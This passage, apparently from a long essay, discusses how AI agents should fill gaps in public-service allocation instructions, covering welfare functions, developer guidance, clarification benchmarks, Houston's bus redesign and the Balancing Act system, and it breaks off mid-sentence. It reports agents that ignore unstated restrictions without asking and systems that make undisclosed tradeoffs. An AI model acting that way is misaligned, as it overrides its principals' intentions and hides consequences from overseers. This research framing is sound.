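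One objection to the lottery is that it discards whatever information the scores contain. Say the ten highest-scoring people of those 40 have a 60% risk of ending up on the street, and the average for all 40 is 52%. Housing the top ten would prevent six such cases and the lottery 5.2. Advocates of lotteries would accept that loss to give the other 30 people a chance, and Rodolfa and colleagues' results suggest that swaps near a cut-off usually lose little. But widening the margin so that the agent treats 80 people as comparable instead of 40 would cut each person's chance to 12.5% and probably lower the average need of those who get a flat. An official should therefore set the margin before seeing the names, and the agent should use an auditable random number generator instead of picking people itself.

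### Return the choice

The simplest way for an agent to avoid overstepping is to explain that the weights are missing and let a principal decide. The agent then doesn't need a theory of justice, and residents know whom to hold responsible for the decision.

But a family facing eviction on Friday can lose its home while the agent waits for an answer. The council may also have left the wording vague because its members could not agree, in which case they may not welcome the question.

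An agent can reduce both problems by going ahead with the allocations nobody disputes. Of the nine councillors described earlier, three wanted 80 hours for the dense district, three wanted 50 and three wanted 33. All nine would give the dense district at least 33 hours and the outlying district at least 20. The agent can timetable those 53 hours immediately and ask only about the other 47.

### Why medicine uses several principles

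Hospitals have long faced such choices and have not found one rule that works. In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examined eight simple principles in four groups and concluded that none is sufficient alone. The first group treats patients equally, through a lottery or first come, first served. The second puts the sickest or the youngest first. The third aims to save the most lives or the most years of life. The fourth favours people who will be useful to others, such as nurses in an epidemic, or who have already made sacrifices.

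Suppose a hospital has three doses of a drug. One patient is dying and has a 30% chance of survival if given all three. Three others each have a 50% chance without the drug and would certainly survive with one dose. Treating the sickest first would save 1.8 people on average. Maximising the number of lives saved would mean giving the three others one dose each, which would save them all but leave the sickest patient with no chance. A lottery for single doses might waste one on the dying patient, who needs three. First come, first served favours people who live nearby or have a good doctor, and youngest first could favour one patient over another because of a few months' difference in age.

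Persad and colleagues recommended combining five of the principles: youngest first, prognosis, number of lives saved, lottery and, in some emergencies, usefulness to others. They modified youngest first so that adolescents and young adults come before infants. A doctor can use such a list to avoid obvious mistakes, but an agent with only the list still lacks the weights it needs to trade off, for example, youth against prognosis.

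### Should scarcity change the weights?

Persad and colleagues held that the right balance depends on the circumstances. Echenique and colleagues turned this idea into a model in which the balance moves towards efficiency as ventilators become scarcer. They judge an allocation by the average chance of survival, $m$, and the lowest chance, $w$:

$$v=(1-\rho)\,m+\rho\,w.$$

Here $v$ is overall welfare and ρ is the weight on the worst-off patients. At ρ = 0 only the average counts, and at ρ = 1 only the lowest chance does. In the simplest version ρ equals $v$, so the worst-off count for more when welfare is higher. Putting $v$ in place of ρ and solving gives

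$$v=\frac{m}{1+m-w}.$$

Switching rules at a trigger would be easier, but it can lead to contradictions. Take the two patients from the first section, whose chances are 20% and 60% without the ventilator and 1.5 times as high with it. Suppose the hospital maximises the average in a crisis, when welfare is below 50%, and helps the worst-off otherwise. If it maximises the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is the average chance, 55%, so there was no crisis and the hospital used the wrong rule. If it helps the weaker patient, welfare is the lowest chance, 30%, so there was a crisis and the hospital again used the wrong rule. An agent could not follow this instruction consistently. The formula above avoids the problem because its weight always matches the welfare level that results from it.

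Echenique and colleagues illustrate the model with weak patients, who have a 10% chance of survival, and strong patients, who have a 50% chance. A ventilator doubles either chance. Suppose there are 100 patients, of whom 15 are weak.

| Ventilators | Survivors, strong first | Survivors, weak first | Lowest chance, strong first | Lowest chance, weak first | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
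| 40 | 64 | 58 | 10% | 20% | Weak first |
| 20 | 54 | 48 | 10% | 20% | Tie |
| 18 | 53 | 47 | 10% | 20% | Strong first |
| 10 | 49 | 45 | 10% | 10% | Strong first |

The model reproduces the shift in crisis standards, but the changing weight accounts for less of it than one might expect. With fewer than 15 ventilators, some weak patients must go without, so the lowest chance of survival is 10% whatever the hospital does, and treating strong patients first is also the better choice at any fixed ρ below 1. Between 15 and 85 ventilators, treating the weak first always means six fewer survivors and raises the lowest chance by ten percentage points. A planner with a fixed ρ above 0.375 would treat the weak first throughout this range. The changing weight leads to a different choice from that planner's only between 15 and 20 ventilators.

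Most of the shift in this comparison therefore comes from using the single lowest chance to measure how the worst-off fare. If ten of the 15 weak patients get ventilators, $w$ does not improve, but the score under the alpha-fair formula would rise. At α = 2, a ventilator for a weak patient adds five times as much to that score as one for a strong patient, so the hospital would treat the weak first even if it had only ten ventilators.

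The result also depends on who counts as part of the society. At 18 ventilators, the model favours strong patients. Including 100 healthy townspeople who are certain to survive raises welfare enough for the model to favour weak patients, although nothing has changed on the ward. Efficiency and priority conflict here only because the ventilator helps strong patients more, raising their chance of survival by 50 points, compared with 10 for weak patients. If it raised a weak patient's chance from 10% to 70% and a strong patient's from 50% to 90%, both would favour the weak patient.

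Real crises have pushed priorities both toward efficiency and toward equity, as the first section noted. When Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, staff evacuated patients who could walk first and the critically ill last. But Echenique and colleagues also point out that during the pandemic, a 2021 US law barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. These cases don't show which choices were right.

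One of their alternative functions gives strict priority to the worst-off until everybody reaches a minimum, then maximises the total. If the bus council set the minimum at 300 trips per district, the outlying district would get about 30 of 100 hours. If the budget fell to 30 hours, the two districts could not both reach the minimum, and the outlying district would get 24 hours. The cut would raise its share from about 30% to 80%. An agent that knows only that the budget has shrunk cannot tell whether its council would want that share to rise or fall.

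### When many agencies use one model

A default that is tolerable in one office can be much worse if the same model applies it everywhere. Creel and Hellman (2022) argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by a single employer or lender may not wrong anyone much, but an algorithm that many of them use can shut the same people out of a large share of their opportunities.

Suppose five agencies each have places for half of the 1,000 people who apply to all of them. If the agencies decide independently, the chance of losing everywhere is

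$$0.5^5\approx 3\%,$$

so about 31 people get nothing. If all five use one model that ranks people the same way, 500 people get nothing and the other 500 get all five services. The number of places is the same in both cases, and each agency's own statistics may look fine.

The harm depends partly on how much a second or third service adds. If a person's benefit grows with the square root of the number of services they receive, the total benefit is about 27% lower with the shared model. One refusal can also worsen the effects of another, since someone without housing support may find it harder to keep a place on a training course.

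Repetition is not always unfair. If the ranking is accurate and the 500 people who miss out have little need, the agencies are right to agree. Repetition is most concerning when the claims are nearly equal or the model makes the same error everywhere.

This strengthens the case for lotteries among comparable claims, as long as each agency holds its own draw. Using different models would also help if their mistakes differ. An agency could instead give extra weight to people whom others have refused, but that would require sharing sensitive records. The random variation in a language model's answers is not an adequate substitute for a lottery, because the odds are unknown and may be far from equal. In the kidney experiments, for example, the models departed from their usual choice in at most 6% of answers.

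### What developers tell their models

The companies that train these models have published guidance on what to do when instructions are incomplete, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which was revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves but to control the side effects carefully.

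OpenAI also wants its models to act with care, which includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agent planning bus service would therefore have reason to consider residents who lose their service, even if the council's instruction mentions only trips.

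Noticing them does not entitle the agent to change the plan. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out overlooked consequences and help a person think again, but OpenAI does not want it to treat its prediction of the person's eventual decision as one already made. So if an agent predicts that the council would choose 70 hours for the dense district after a proper debate, it may tell the council so, but not print that timetable as though the council had voted for it.

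Mowshowitz reports that under the Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. The revision also made the rule about controlling and communicating side effects one that users can override. This may change little in practice, but an agency that relies on the rule to protect people its stated aim doesn't cover would do well to repeat it in its own instructions. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

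Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It distinguishes Claude's principals from other people whose interests Claude should consider. In the bus case, the council and its staff are the principals, and the residents of both districts belong mainly to the second group. The residents cannot direct the agent, but it should still consider their interests.

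Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. In one of its examples, a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent told to maximise trips should point out that the outlying district will have no buses, but should not redesign the timetable to suit its own idea of fairness.

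Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect the right of businesses that deploy it to make reasonable product decisions without giving reasons. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a task done, it can voice its concerns and then do it the user's way. The constitution generally puts ethics before helpfulness, so Claude might refuse a plan designed to punish a minority. But this probably does not permit Claude to overrule a council that prefers α = 0.5 to α = 2, since decent people hold both views. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it, so a public body should check which kind it is buying.

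Both companies thus want a model to look beyond the literal instruction and still leave the principal's decisions to the principal.

### Which default is an agent entitled to apply?

The arguments for the six defaults mostly concern which allocation is best. If Parfit is right, priority to the worse-off is a good policy for the council to adopt, and an agent can present that argument when it asks for a decision. But a strong argument does not give the agent the council's authority. Two agents with equally good arguments could reach different values of α, and residents could not vote either of them out.

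An agent is most clearly justified when it removes waste. Putting idle bus-hours to use is usually well within its job, although the council may still need to decide who gets the extra trips. The agent should also follow weights that somebody has set. If the council chose to maximise trips knowing that the outlying district would lose its buses, and the plan is lawful, then the council has set α = 0, and the agent can object but should carry out the plan. If nothing suggests that anyone noticed the consequence, the agent should raise it before publishing the timetable, because people may sell a house or leave a job once their bus disappears.

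When a real gap remains, the best default is for the agent to return the choice to whoever is responsible for it, if they can answer in time. If they can't, the agent should usually continue a lawful past practice for as short a time as possible, label the plan as provisional, and record what it left undecided. In the bus case, it would run last year's 60 and 40 hours until the council meets. A new programme has no past practice, so reasonable stopgaps are to split divisible resources evenly and hold a lottery among comparable claims to indivisible ones. These methods still require the agent to make some judgments about who deserves more, but only a few.

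The exception is when following past practice would cause irreversible harm. Suppose the office in the first section's rent example normally pays out in order of application, and the two households facing eviction this week applied last. If a month's rent for each would delay the evictions, the agent could pay that and hold the other ten months of support until an official decides on Monday. Those ten months would cover only one full package for another household, but the official would still have most of the options that would be lost if the two families had already been evicted.

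Continuing the existing split is also a choice of weights, as someone who thinks the split is unjust will point out. But people can usually find out who adopted an old practice, and they have ways to challenge it. This defence is weaker if the practice arose by accident, and weaker still if the agent's provisional plan quietly runs for years. An end date would help. If the bus agent's timetable expires after a month, the council has to vote on the split or at least extend the timetable openly.

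## When should an agent stop and ask?

When its instructions leave a real gap, an agent should usually return the choice to the officials responsible for it. But almost every instruction leaves something open, and officials don't have time for every question an agent could raise. An agent can pick out the questions that matter in four steps:

1. List everyone who could gain or lose, including people the stated aim doesn't mention.
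2. Work out the best allocation for each set of weights that a principal might reasonably hold.
3. If the best allocation hardly changes, carry it out and record which weights were tested.
4. If it changes a lot, compare the harm a wrong guess could do with the cost of waiting for an answer.

Steps 2 and 3 are a sensitivity analysis, which engineers and economists normally apply to uncertain facts. The post series *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* applies it to uncertain values.

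### Testing whether the weights matter

In the bus example, the dense district's best share falls from 100 hours to 20 as α, the aversion to inequality, rises. The choice of α affects the allocation too much for the agent to ignore, so it has to go on to step 4.

Now suppose an hour yields 20 trips in either district. The best split is then 50 hours each for every α above zero. At α = 0 all splits produce the same total, so 50 hours each is as good as any other. Councillors who disagree strongly about inequality could all accept this timetable, so the agent can go ahead without asking.

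It can be misleading to look only at how far the hours move. If an hour yields 11 trips in the dense district and 10 in the outlying one, the dense district gets all 100 hours at α = 0 but only about 48 when the worst-off district has strict priority. Yet an even split costs little on either view. It produces 1,050 trips out of a possible 1,100, and the worst-off district gets 500 out of a possible 524, so both fall short by about 4.5%. If an hour yields $k$ times as many trips in the dense district, the largest shortfall of an even split is

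$$\frac{k-1}{2k},$$

measured by the generalized mean from the first section. This is 10% for $k=1.25$ and 37.5% for $k=4$. The agent should therefore check how much a compromise would lose, and the agency should decide in advance how large a loss it considers small.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the exponent in the generalized mean. It presents algorithms that find a small portfolio of policies, at least one of which is close to the best for any exponent. An agent could use the size of this portfolio to decide whether to ask, since it has little reason to do so when a single plan is enough. For the bus agency, the best single plan gives each district 50 hours, which guarantees only 62.5% of the highest score whatever the exponent. A portfolio of three plans, which give the dense district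 100, 50 and 20 hours, raises the guarantee to 87%, but somebody has to choose among them.

Varying α does not cover every view of fairness. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) distinguishes formulas based on relative gaps, such as alpha-fairness, from the Kolm family, based on absolute gaps, and the Gini family, based on people's ranks. A council using a Kolm function might accept a gap of 600 trips between the districts whatever the budget. The dense district would then get 32 of 100 hours but only 52 of 200, whereas α = 2 would give it a third in both cases.

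Groups can also have different weights. In the version with 20 trips per hour everywhere, suppose the outlying district is poorer and the council counts each trip there twice. The outlying district then gets all the hours at α = 0 and two thirds of them at α = 1. An agent that varied only α and not the weights would have gone ahead with an even split and missed the disagreement.

### What an answer is worth

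Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much better the decision is likely to be with the answer than without it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into a language-model agent. The agent lists what the user might mean, estimates how likely each meaning is and simulates the user's answers. In simplified form, it asks only if

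$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid\text{answer}]\Big]-c>\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

where $U(a)$ is the benefit of action $a$ and $c$ is the cost of asking.

Suppose the council wants extra buses "for the market", which could mean the Saturday or the Sunday market. Buses on the right day would carry 400 people and buses on the wrong day 50. If both days are equally likely, guessing yields 225 trips on average, so an answer is worth 175 trips. If the agent is 95% sure that the council means Saturday, an answer is worth only 17.5 trips, which probably doesn't justify taking an official's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with no direct benefit can still be worth asking if it makes a later one useful. For example, finding out who approves the timetable tells the agent whom to ask about the split.

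The rule works for the market because everyone involved would count trips. When the agent doesn't know how to divide hours between districts, it lacks the council's welfare function, so it has no agreed $U$ for measuring the loss from a wrong choice. Averaging over the possible functions does not solve this. The best split scores 4,000 at α = 0, about 141 at α = 0.5 and about −0.002 at α = 2. An agent that considered these three values equally likely and averaged the scores would follow α = 0 almost completely, just because its scores are larger.

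Often the agent can avoid the problem by using each function separately to compare waiting with guessing. Suppose the trip figures are weekly, the timetable will run for a year and the council can answer in two weeks. The agent can guess 50 hours each for the whole year, or wait and keep last year's 60 and 40 until the council decides.

| What the council would choose | Loss from guessing | Loss from waiting |
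|---|---|---|
| Most trips (α = 0) | 78,000 trips in total | 2,400 trips in total |
| Nash product (α = 1) | None | 2% of the score for two weeks |
| Strict priority to the worse-off | 15,600 trips in the outlying district | 800 trips in the outlying district |

Waiting is much better in the top and bottom rows and slightly worse in the middle one, so the agent can tell that it should ask without knowing exactly how much weight to give each row. It would need exact weights if an answer took six months, or if waiting meant that a family lost its home.

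### Minimax regret

Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral uncertainty, when someone doesn't know which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on comparisons between theories and another on "variance voting", which rescales the theories' scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance across the options. Sceptics hold that comparisons between theories never make sense. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, takes a middle position, arguing that theories can be comparable if they share strong enough principles.

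The alpha-fair functions do share something. If both districts have 800 trips, the generalized mean is 800 for every α. An agent could use this as a common scale and choose the plan whose largest possible shortfall is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2012) uses it to divide computing resources when the users' utility functions are uncertain. The maximum regret of an allocation is the most it could lose if an adversary picked the true functions. For the buses, let $M_\alpha(x)$ be the generalized mean when the dense district gets $x$ hours. The agent picks the $x$ that minimises

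$$\max_\alpha\left(1-\frac{M_\alpha(x)}{\max_y M_\alpha(y)}\right).$$

The result is 50 hours for the dense district, with a maximum regret of 37.5%. Giving that district more hours would push the regret for the worst-off above 37.5%, and giving it fewer would do the same for the total.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities and is less conservative than maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now and how many would prefer a new policy, but not how much they would gain or lose. Maximin keeps the current policy however the vote goes. Minimax regret adopts the new one if the share of people who prefer it exceeds current average welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, for example if 60% prefer it and average welfare is 0.5. An agent that used maximin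 to avoid choosing how to weight people's welfare would be siding with the people most averse to inequality. Echenique and colleagues study functions that score an allocation using the least favourable weights in a set, and the larger the set, the more these functions favour the worst-off.

Minimax regret has a similar weakness: its answer depends on how the agent normalises the scores and which values of α it includes. Suppose the agent scores the worst split between 20 and 100 hours as 0 and the best as 1 under each function, instead of using percentages of the best. The dense district then gets 60 hours, not 50. If the agent keeps the percentages but leaves out values of α above 1 as too extreme, the district gets about 78. In an online discussion of *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM*, one participant calls normalisation a "cop-out", because choosing a scheme amounts to choosing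 how to trade the theories off against each other. That is a fair objection to calling 50 hours the correct compromise. The calculation still helps the agent decide whether to ask, since regret is high under each of these choices, except perhaps when values of α above 1 are left out, where it is 17%.

### Do agents notice that they should ask?

All of this assumes that an agent notices the gap. Researchers tested this several times in 2026, mainly by removing information from tasks and watching whether agents asked for it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete versions of tasks that involved using software tools, doing office work or repairing code. A simulated user who knew the missing details answered relevant questions. The table shows how often each model asked, and how many percentage points the chance to ask added to its success rate over three attempts.

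| Model | Tool use: asked | Gain | Office work: asked | Gain | Code repair: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 87% | 7 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31 | 48% | 7 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 79% | 6 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 18% | 5 | 12% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 32% | 4 | 0% | −1 |

Asking helped a lot in the tool tasks, but complete instructions worked better. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in all of the original tasks, 47% of the incomplete ones, and 78% of the incomplete ones when it could ask. A low rate of asking is not always a fault, because models could infer some of the missing details. Vague words are more worrying for public bodies. When the researchers replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", models often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to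 notice. "Equitable" and "neediest" may mislead an agent in the same way as "the file".

The problem seems to persist in newer models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 20,160 runs on complete and incomplete versions of 48 tasks. Each model ran in four different harnesses (the software that manages an agent's memory and tools). On the incomplete versions, agents asked in an average of 27% of runs with one harness and 9–11% with the other three. An agency that buys a model and a harness separately should therefore test them together.

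Results also depended on what the instructions left out. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 77% when they had full instructions, so the problem was at least visible. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on using certain records, they completed 78% of tasks but obeyed the restriction in only 5% of runs, and they rarely asked. A council that wants every district to keep some service but doesn't say so has left out this kind of restriction, and it would receive a finished timetable with no sign of trouble. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success by 24 points for missing goals but only three for missing restrictions.

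Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four open models planning puzzles in which a person had stated only some of their goals. They generated 500 puzzles of five types, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. No model asked a question unprompted, although the prompts requested an immediate answer. When the researchers told three of the models to ask first, the results were mixed. With one prompt, Gemma identified the full set of goals in 47% of block puzzles after asking, up from 11%. With another, Qwen's success rate fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave wrong answers, which may explain part of the decline.

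More reasoning may not help an agent decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that standard agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. They also tested their own method, which weighs each question's value, in a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of these preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

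Prompts can also have agents separate doubt about an action from doubt about the request. A bus agent might be sure that its timetable produces the most trips but unsure whether the council wants that. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models give one rating for their confidence in an action and another for how incomplete the request was, and ask for clarification if the second reached 0.5. Half the requests were incomplete. On household tasks, this improved a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise by 73% over a prompt with a single confidence rating. But on incomplete shopping requests, GLM-4.7 asked 83% of the time and GPT-5.1 only about 10%. The extra instructions may also have distracted the models slightly, since average success across all the tests was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% with the simpler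 prompt.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting was not enough, because their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Training seems more promising. With the method in *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents, rewarding it when an answer made the customer's true goal more predictable. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success.

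A separate program can also check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. She and her colleagues built one that searches the request and its context for evidence supporting each proposed action. On one benchmark, it let through 2.1% of misaligned actions, compared with 44.3% when a language model was the judge. For a bus timetable, such a program could check whether anything in the council's instructions supports the chosen split.

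These experiments mostly test whether agents ask about missing facts and goals, and the researchers always have the right answer. A simulated shopper knows which colour of shirt to buy, but nine councillors may not agree about the buses. An agent that reliably asks for a missing file name might still treat the split between districts as something to calculate rather than ask about. Researchers could test this by giving agents the bus problem with both the weights and some facts missing, and counting how many ask only about the facts.

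### What to do while waiting

An agent can usually do part of its work before it gets an answer. Suppose a council has 50 emergency heating grants for "the most vulnerable" households, which could mean those with the lowest incomes or those with the most serious illnesses. The agent makes both lists of 50 and finds 35 households on both. If those are the only two possible meanings, the agent can pay those 35 immediately. That leaves 15 grants and 30 households that are on only one list.

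If four of the 30 households have no heating at all, their cases are urgent and the agent can pay them next, which leaves officials 11 grants to allocate. It can lend electric heaters to the other 26, because the council can take the heaters back and give them to someone else.

An agent has less need to ask before taking a step that can be reversed. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall. Public services can seldom rely on corrections to this extent, because a step is reversible only if the people affected can recover what they lost. A council can restore a bus route in a day, but it can't give back a job that someone lost because the bus didn't come. Some of the people harmed may also never complain.

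A provisional rule with an end date does little good if the agent makes longer commitments in the meantime, such as a three-year lease on a depot in the dense district.

### Asking too often

According to Pu and colleagues, a question interrupts someone, delays the work and, if it is unnecessary, reduces trust in the agent. In public services, too many questions can also make approval meaningless. Suppose an official has two hours a day for an agent's questions and needs five minutes to consider each one properly, which is enough time for 24. If the agent sends 240, the official has 30 seconds for each and will probably approve most of them unread. The records will then show that a person made 240 decisions that the agent really made, and people who want to challenge one will find it harder to learn how it was made.

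The agent can ask fewer questions by asking about rules instead of cases. If all 240 questions depend on what "neediest" means, one answer could settle most of them. The agent can rank the rest by how much the outcome changes across the plausible weights and send only as many as officials have time to read.

Agencies also influence how often an agent asks, sometimes without realising it. In one of Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs with the original prompt, and asking raised task progress by 23 percentage points. When the prompt described the user as very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details, the model asked 124 questions and the gain fell to 17 points. A manager who adds such a sentence to protect staff time also lets the agent make more decisions alone.

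An agency can check whether its agent asks too often or too rarely. It can tell officials that it will occasionally include a plan with an obvious mistake among those awaiting approval, then count how many of these they catch. It can also have someone review a random sample of the decisions the agent made without asking.

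## How can an agent show officials the tradeoff?

Since α means little to most councillors, an agent should show them what each option would do to people's bus service. Transit planners had a way to do this long before language models existed.

### Houston's choice between ridership and coverage

The transit consultant Jarrett Walker distinguishes two purposes of bus service. Ridership service runs where it will attract the most passengers, while coverage service gives people a bus within reach even if few of them use it. Walker asks a transit board what share of its budget should go to each. A board might choose 60% for ridership and 40% for coverage. According to Walker's site, Human Transit, there is "no technical answer", because the choice depends on a city's values.

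In the bus example, suppose ridership hours go to the dense district and coverage hours to the outlying one. A board can then choose 80% ridership and 20% coverage, without seeing the formula, and get the same timetable as a board that sets α = 0.5.

Human Transit's *Houston's reimagined network* (2015) describes how Houston's transit agency, METRO, made this choice. Walker estimated that 55–60% of METRO's service was where it would be if ridership were the only goal. After considering several scenarios, the board asked for a plan that raised this share to 80%. With no new money, coverage service had to shrink by about half.

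Smart Growth America's *Houston, we have a solution* describes how riders, drivers, business owners and social service agencies gave input early on. They split into groups, and each group got a map of the service area and a fixed number of points that represented METRO's budget, so adding service in one place meant accepting less in another. In a further exercise, they worked out how much service would move from low-ridership to high-ridership areas, and they and the board could see on a map who would be affected.

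The board adopted the plan in February 2015, and the new network opened that August. NACTO's *Metro Bus Network Redesign, Houston* reports that within a few months, local bus ridership was up 4.3% and Sunday ridership 30%, with almost no increase in operating costs. Ridership on the whole local network rose 11% in a year, but new light rail lines had also opened recently, so the redesign may not explain the whole increase. Brazeal (2016), in *Houston Buses Gain Ridership While Bus Systems Around the Country Struggle*, gives a gain of 3% after a year, far below the hope in the headline of Next City's *How Houston Could Increase Bus Ridership by 25 Percent*.

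A case study on the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, forecast that 94% of riders could still board at their current stop, and NACTO reports that less than 0.5% of riders ended up more than a quarter of a mile from service. These figures make the losses look small, but they count only existing riders and leave out any drop in frequency at stops that stay open. Walker recalls that people in the areas that lost service were "beyond furious", and warns transit boards that some people who say a cut will destroy their lives will be right.

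Ridership and coverage also don't match efficiency and equity exactly. In a comment on Walker's post, Christof Spieler pointed out that most low-income residents of Houston live in apartments, in areas dense enough for frequent buses, so many of them gained from the shift towards ridership. Another reader objected that almost two million people would be left with an hourly bus at best.

Coverage combines two ideas of fairness. Walker justifies it partly because every area pays taxes and expects some service, which favours equal shares, and partly because a few people need a bus very badly, which favours priority to the worst-off. If a board sets aside 20 hours for coverage, an agent could give two hours to each of ten neighbourhoods or ten hours to each of the two where the most people have no car. The agent would also have to ask the board which of these it prefers.

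### Letting the user choose the welfare function

Walker and METRO's planners turned the board's percentage into routes themselves. A language model can help turn a request into a plan, but it may also make the tradeoff without disclosing it. *Balancing Act*, by Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, presents a system called the Social Choice Language Model that is meant to prevent this.

The test problem comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends new and expectant mothers weekly health messages by phone. Health workers can call only some of the mothers each week to encourage them to keep listening. The simulations had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. A short program called a reward function sets how much each mother's engagement counts, and a planner then picks the mothers for whom a call would add the most.

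Suppose a health worker asks the system to "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". One reward function could count only mothers who are both poor and older. Another could count mothers who meet one criterion once and those who meet both twice. Both are reasonable readings of the request, but they lead to different calls.

An earlier system, the Decision-Language Model, used a language model both to write reward functions and to choose among them. Verma and colleagues found that its choices sometimes strongly favoured one of the two groups. It also sometimes chose a dominated function, one that was worse for both groups than another it had already written. Its choices had side effects that its output did not report. In one case, when asked to prioritize people with low incomes, it chose a function that reduced engagement among highly educated people, whom the request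 had not mentioned.

The new system separates these tasks:

1. A language model writes four reward functions, sees simulated results for each and picks one as the starting point for the next round. After five rounds there are 20 candidates.
2. A separate scorer rates every candidate against each part of the request. It either simulates the result or asks a language model for a rating from 1 to 5.
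3. A welfare function that the user has chosen combines the ratings and selects one candidate.

The choice in step 3 can matter a lot. Suppose four candidates raise the two groups' engagement by these percentages:

| Candidate | Low-income | Older | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 22 | 8 | 30 | 176 | 8 |
| C | 14 | 12 | 26 | 168 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 | 6 |

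Maximizing the sum selects A, maximizing the product (the Nash rule) selects B, and maximizing the minimum selects C. None of these rules selects D, because C is better for both groups.

The full version, *Balancing Act* (2024), reports average results for 12 two-part requests, each tested on 15 simulated problems that used ARMMAN's data. It reports changes relative to a plan that gives no group priority.

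| Method | Both groups' changes added together | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Earlier system | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| New system, highest sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| New system, highest product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| New system, highest minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Highest sum, with a language model as scorer | 8.7% | −6.5% |

The earlier system typically left one of the two groups that the user wanted to help worse off than if the user had made no request. The new system avoided this when it scored candidates by simulation. Verma and colleagues write that it also beat the earlier methods when a language model did the scoring, but the last row shows that it didn't beat them for the group that did worse.

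When the researchers counted only the most extreme bracket, such as the very lowest incomes, the highest-minimum rule gave up almost half of the combined gain without helping the worse-off group more. But when they counted the three most extreme brackets, the worse-off group lost 2.0% under the highest-minimum rule and 4.4% under the highest-sum rule. A health worker who saw only one of these comparisons could misjudge whether the more protective rule was worth the smaller combined gain.

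Users can also ask the system not to shift engagement between groups they haven't mentioned. In the new system, this request cut such shifts by about two thirds. When the researchers added it to the earlier system's prompt, the shifts hardly changed and the prioritised groups' gain disappeared. Prioritising groups also reduced total engagement by 5.4%. A request to keep the total high cut that loss to 3.9%, but the prioritised groups' gain fell from 13.1% to 8.9%.

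The scorer doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each rating is between $q$ times and $1/q$ times its true value, with $q$ no greater than 1. Let $W$ be the true welfare score of a candidate and $\tilde W$ the score from the noisy ratings. The system picks the candidate with the highest $\tilde W$, so

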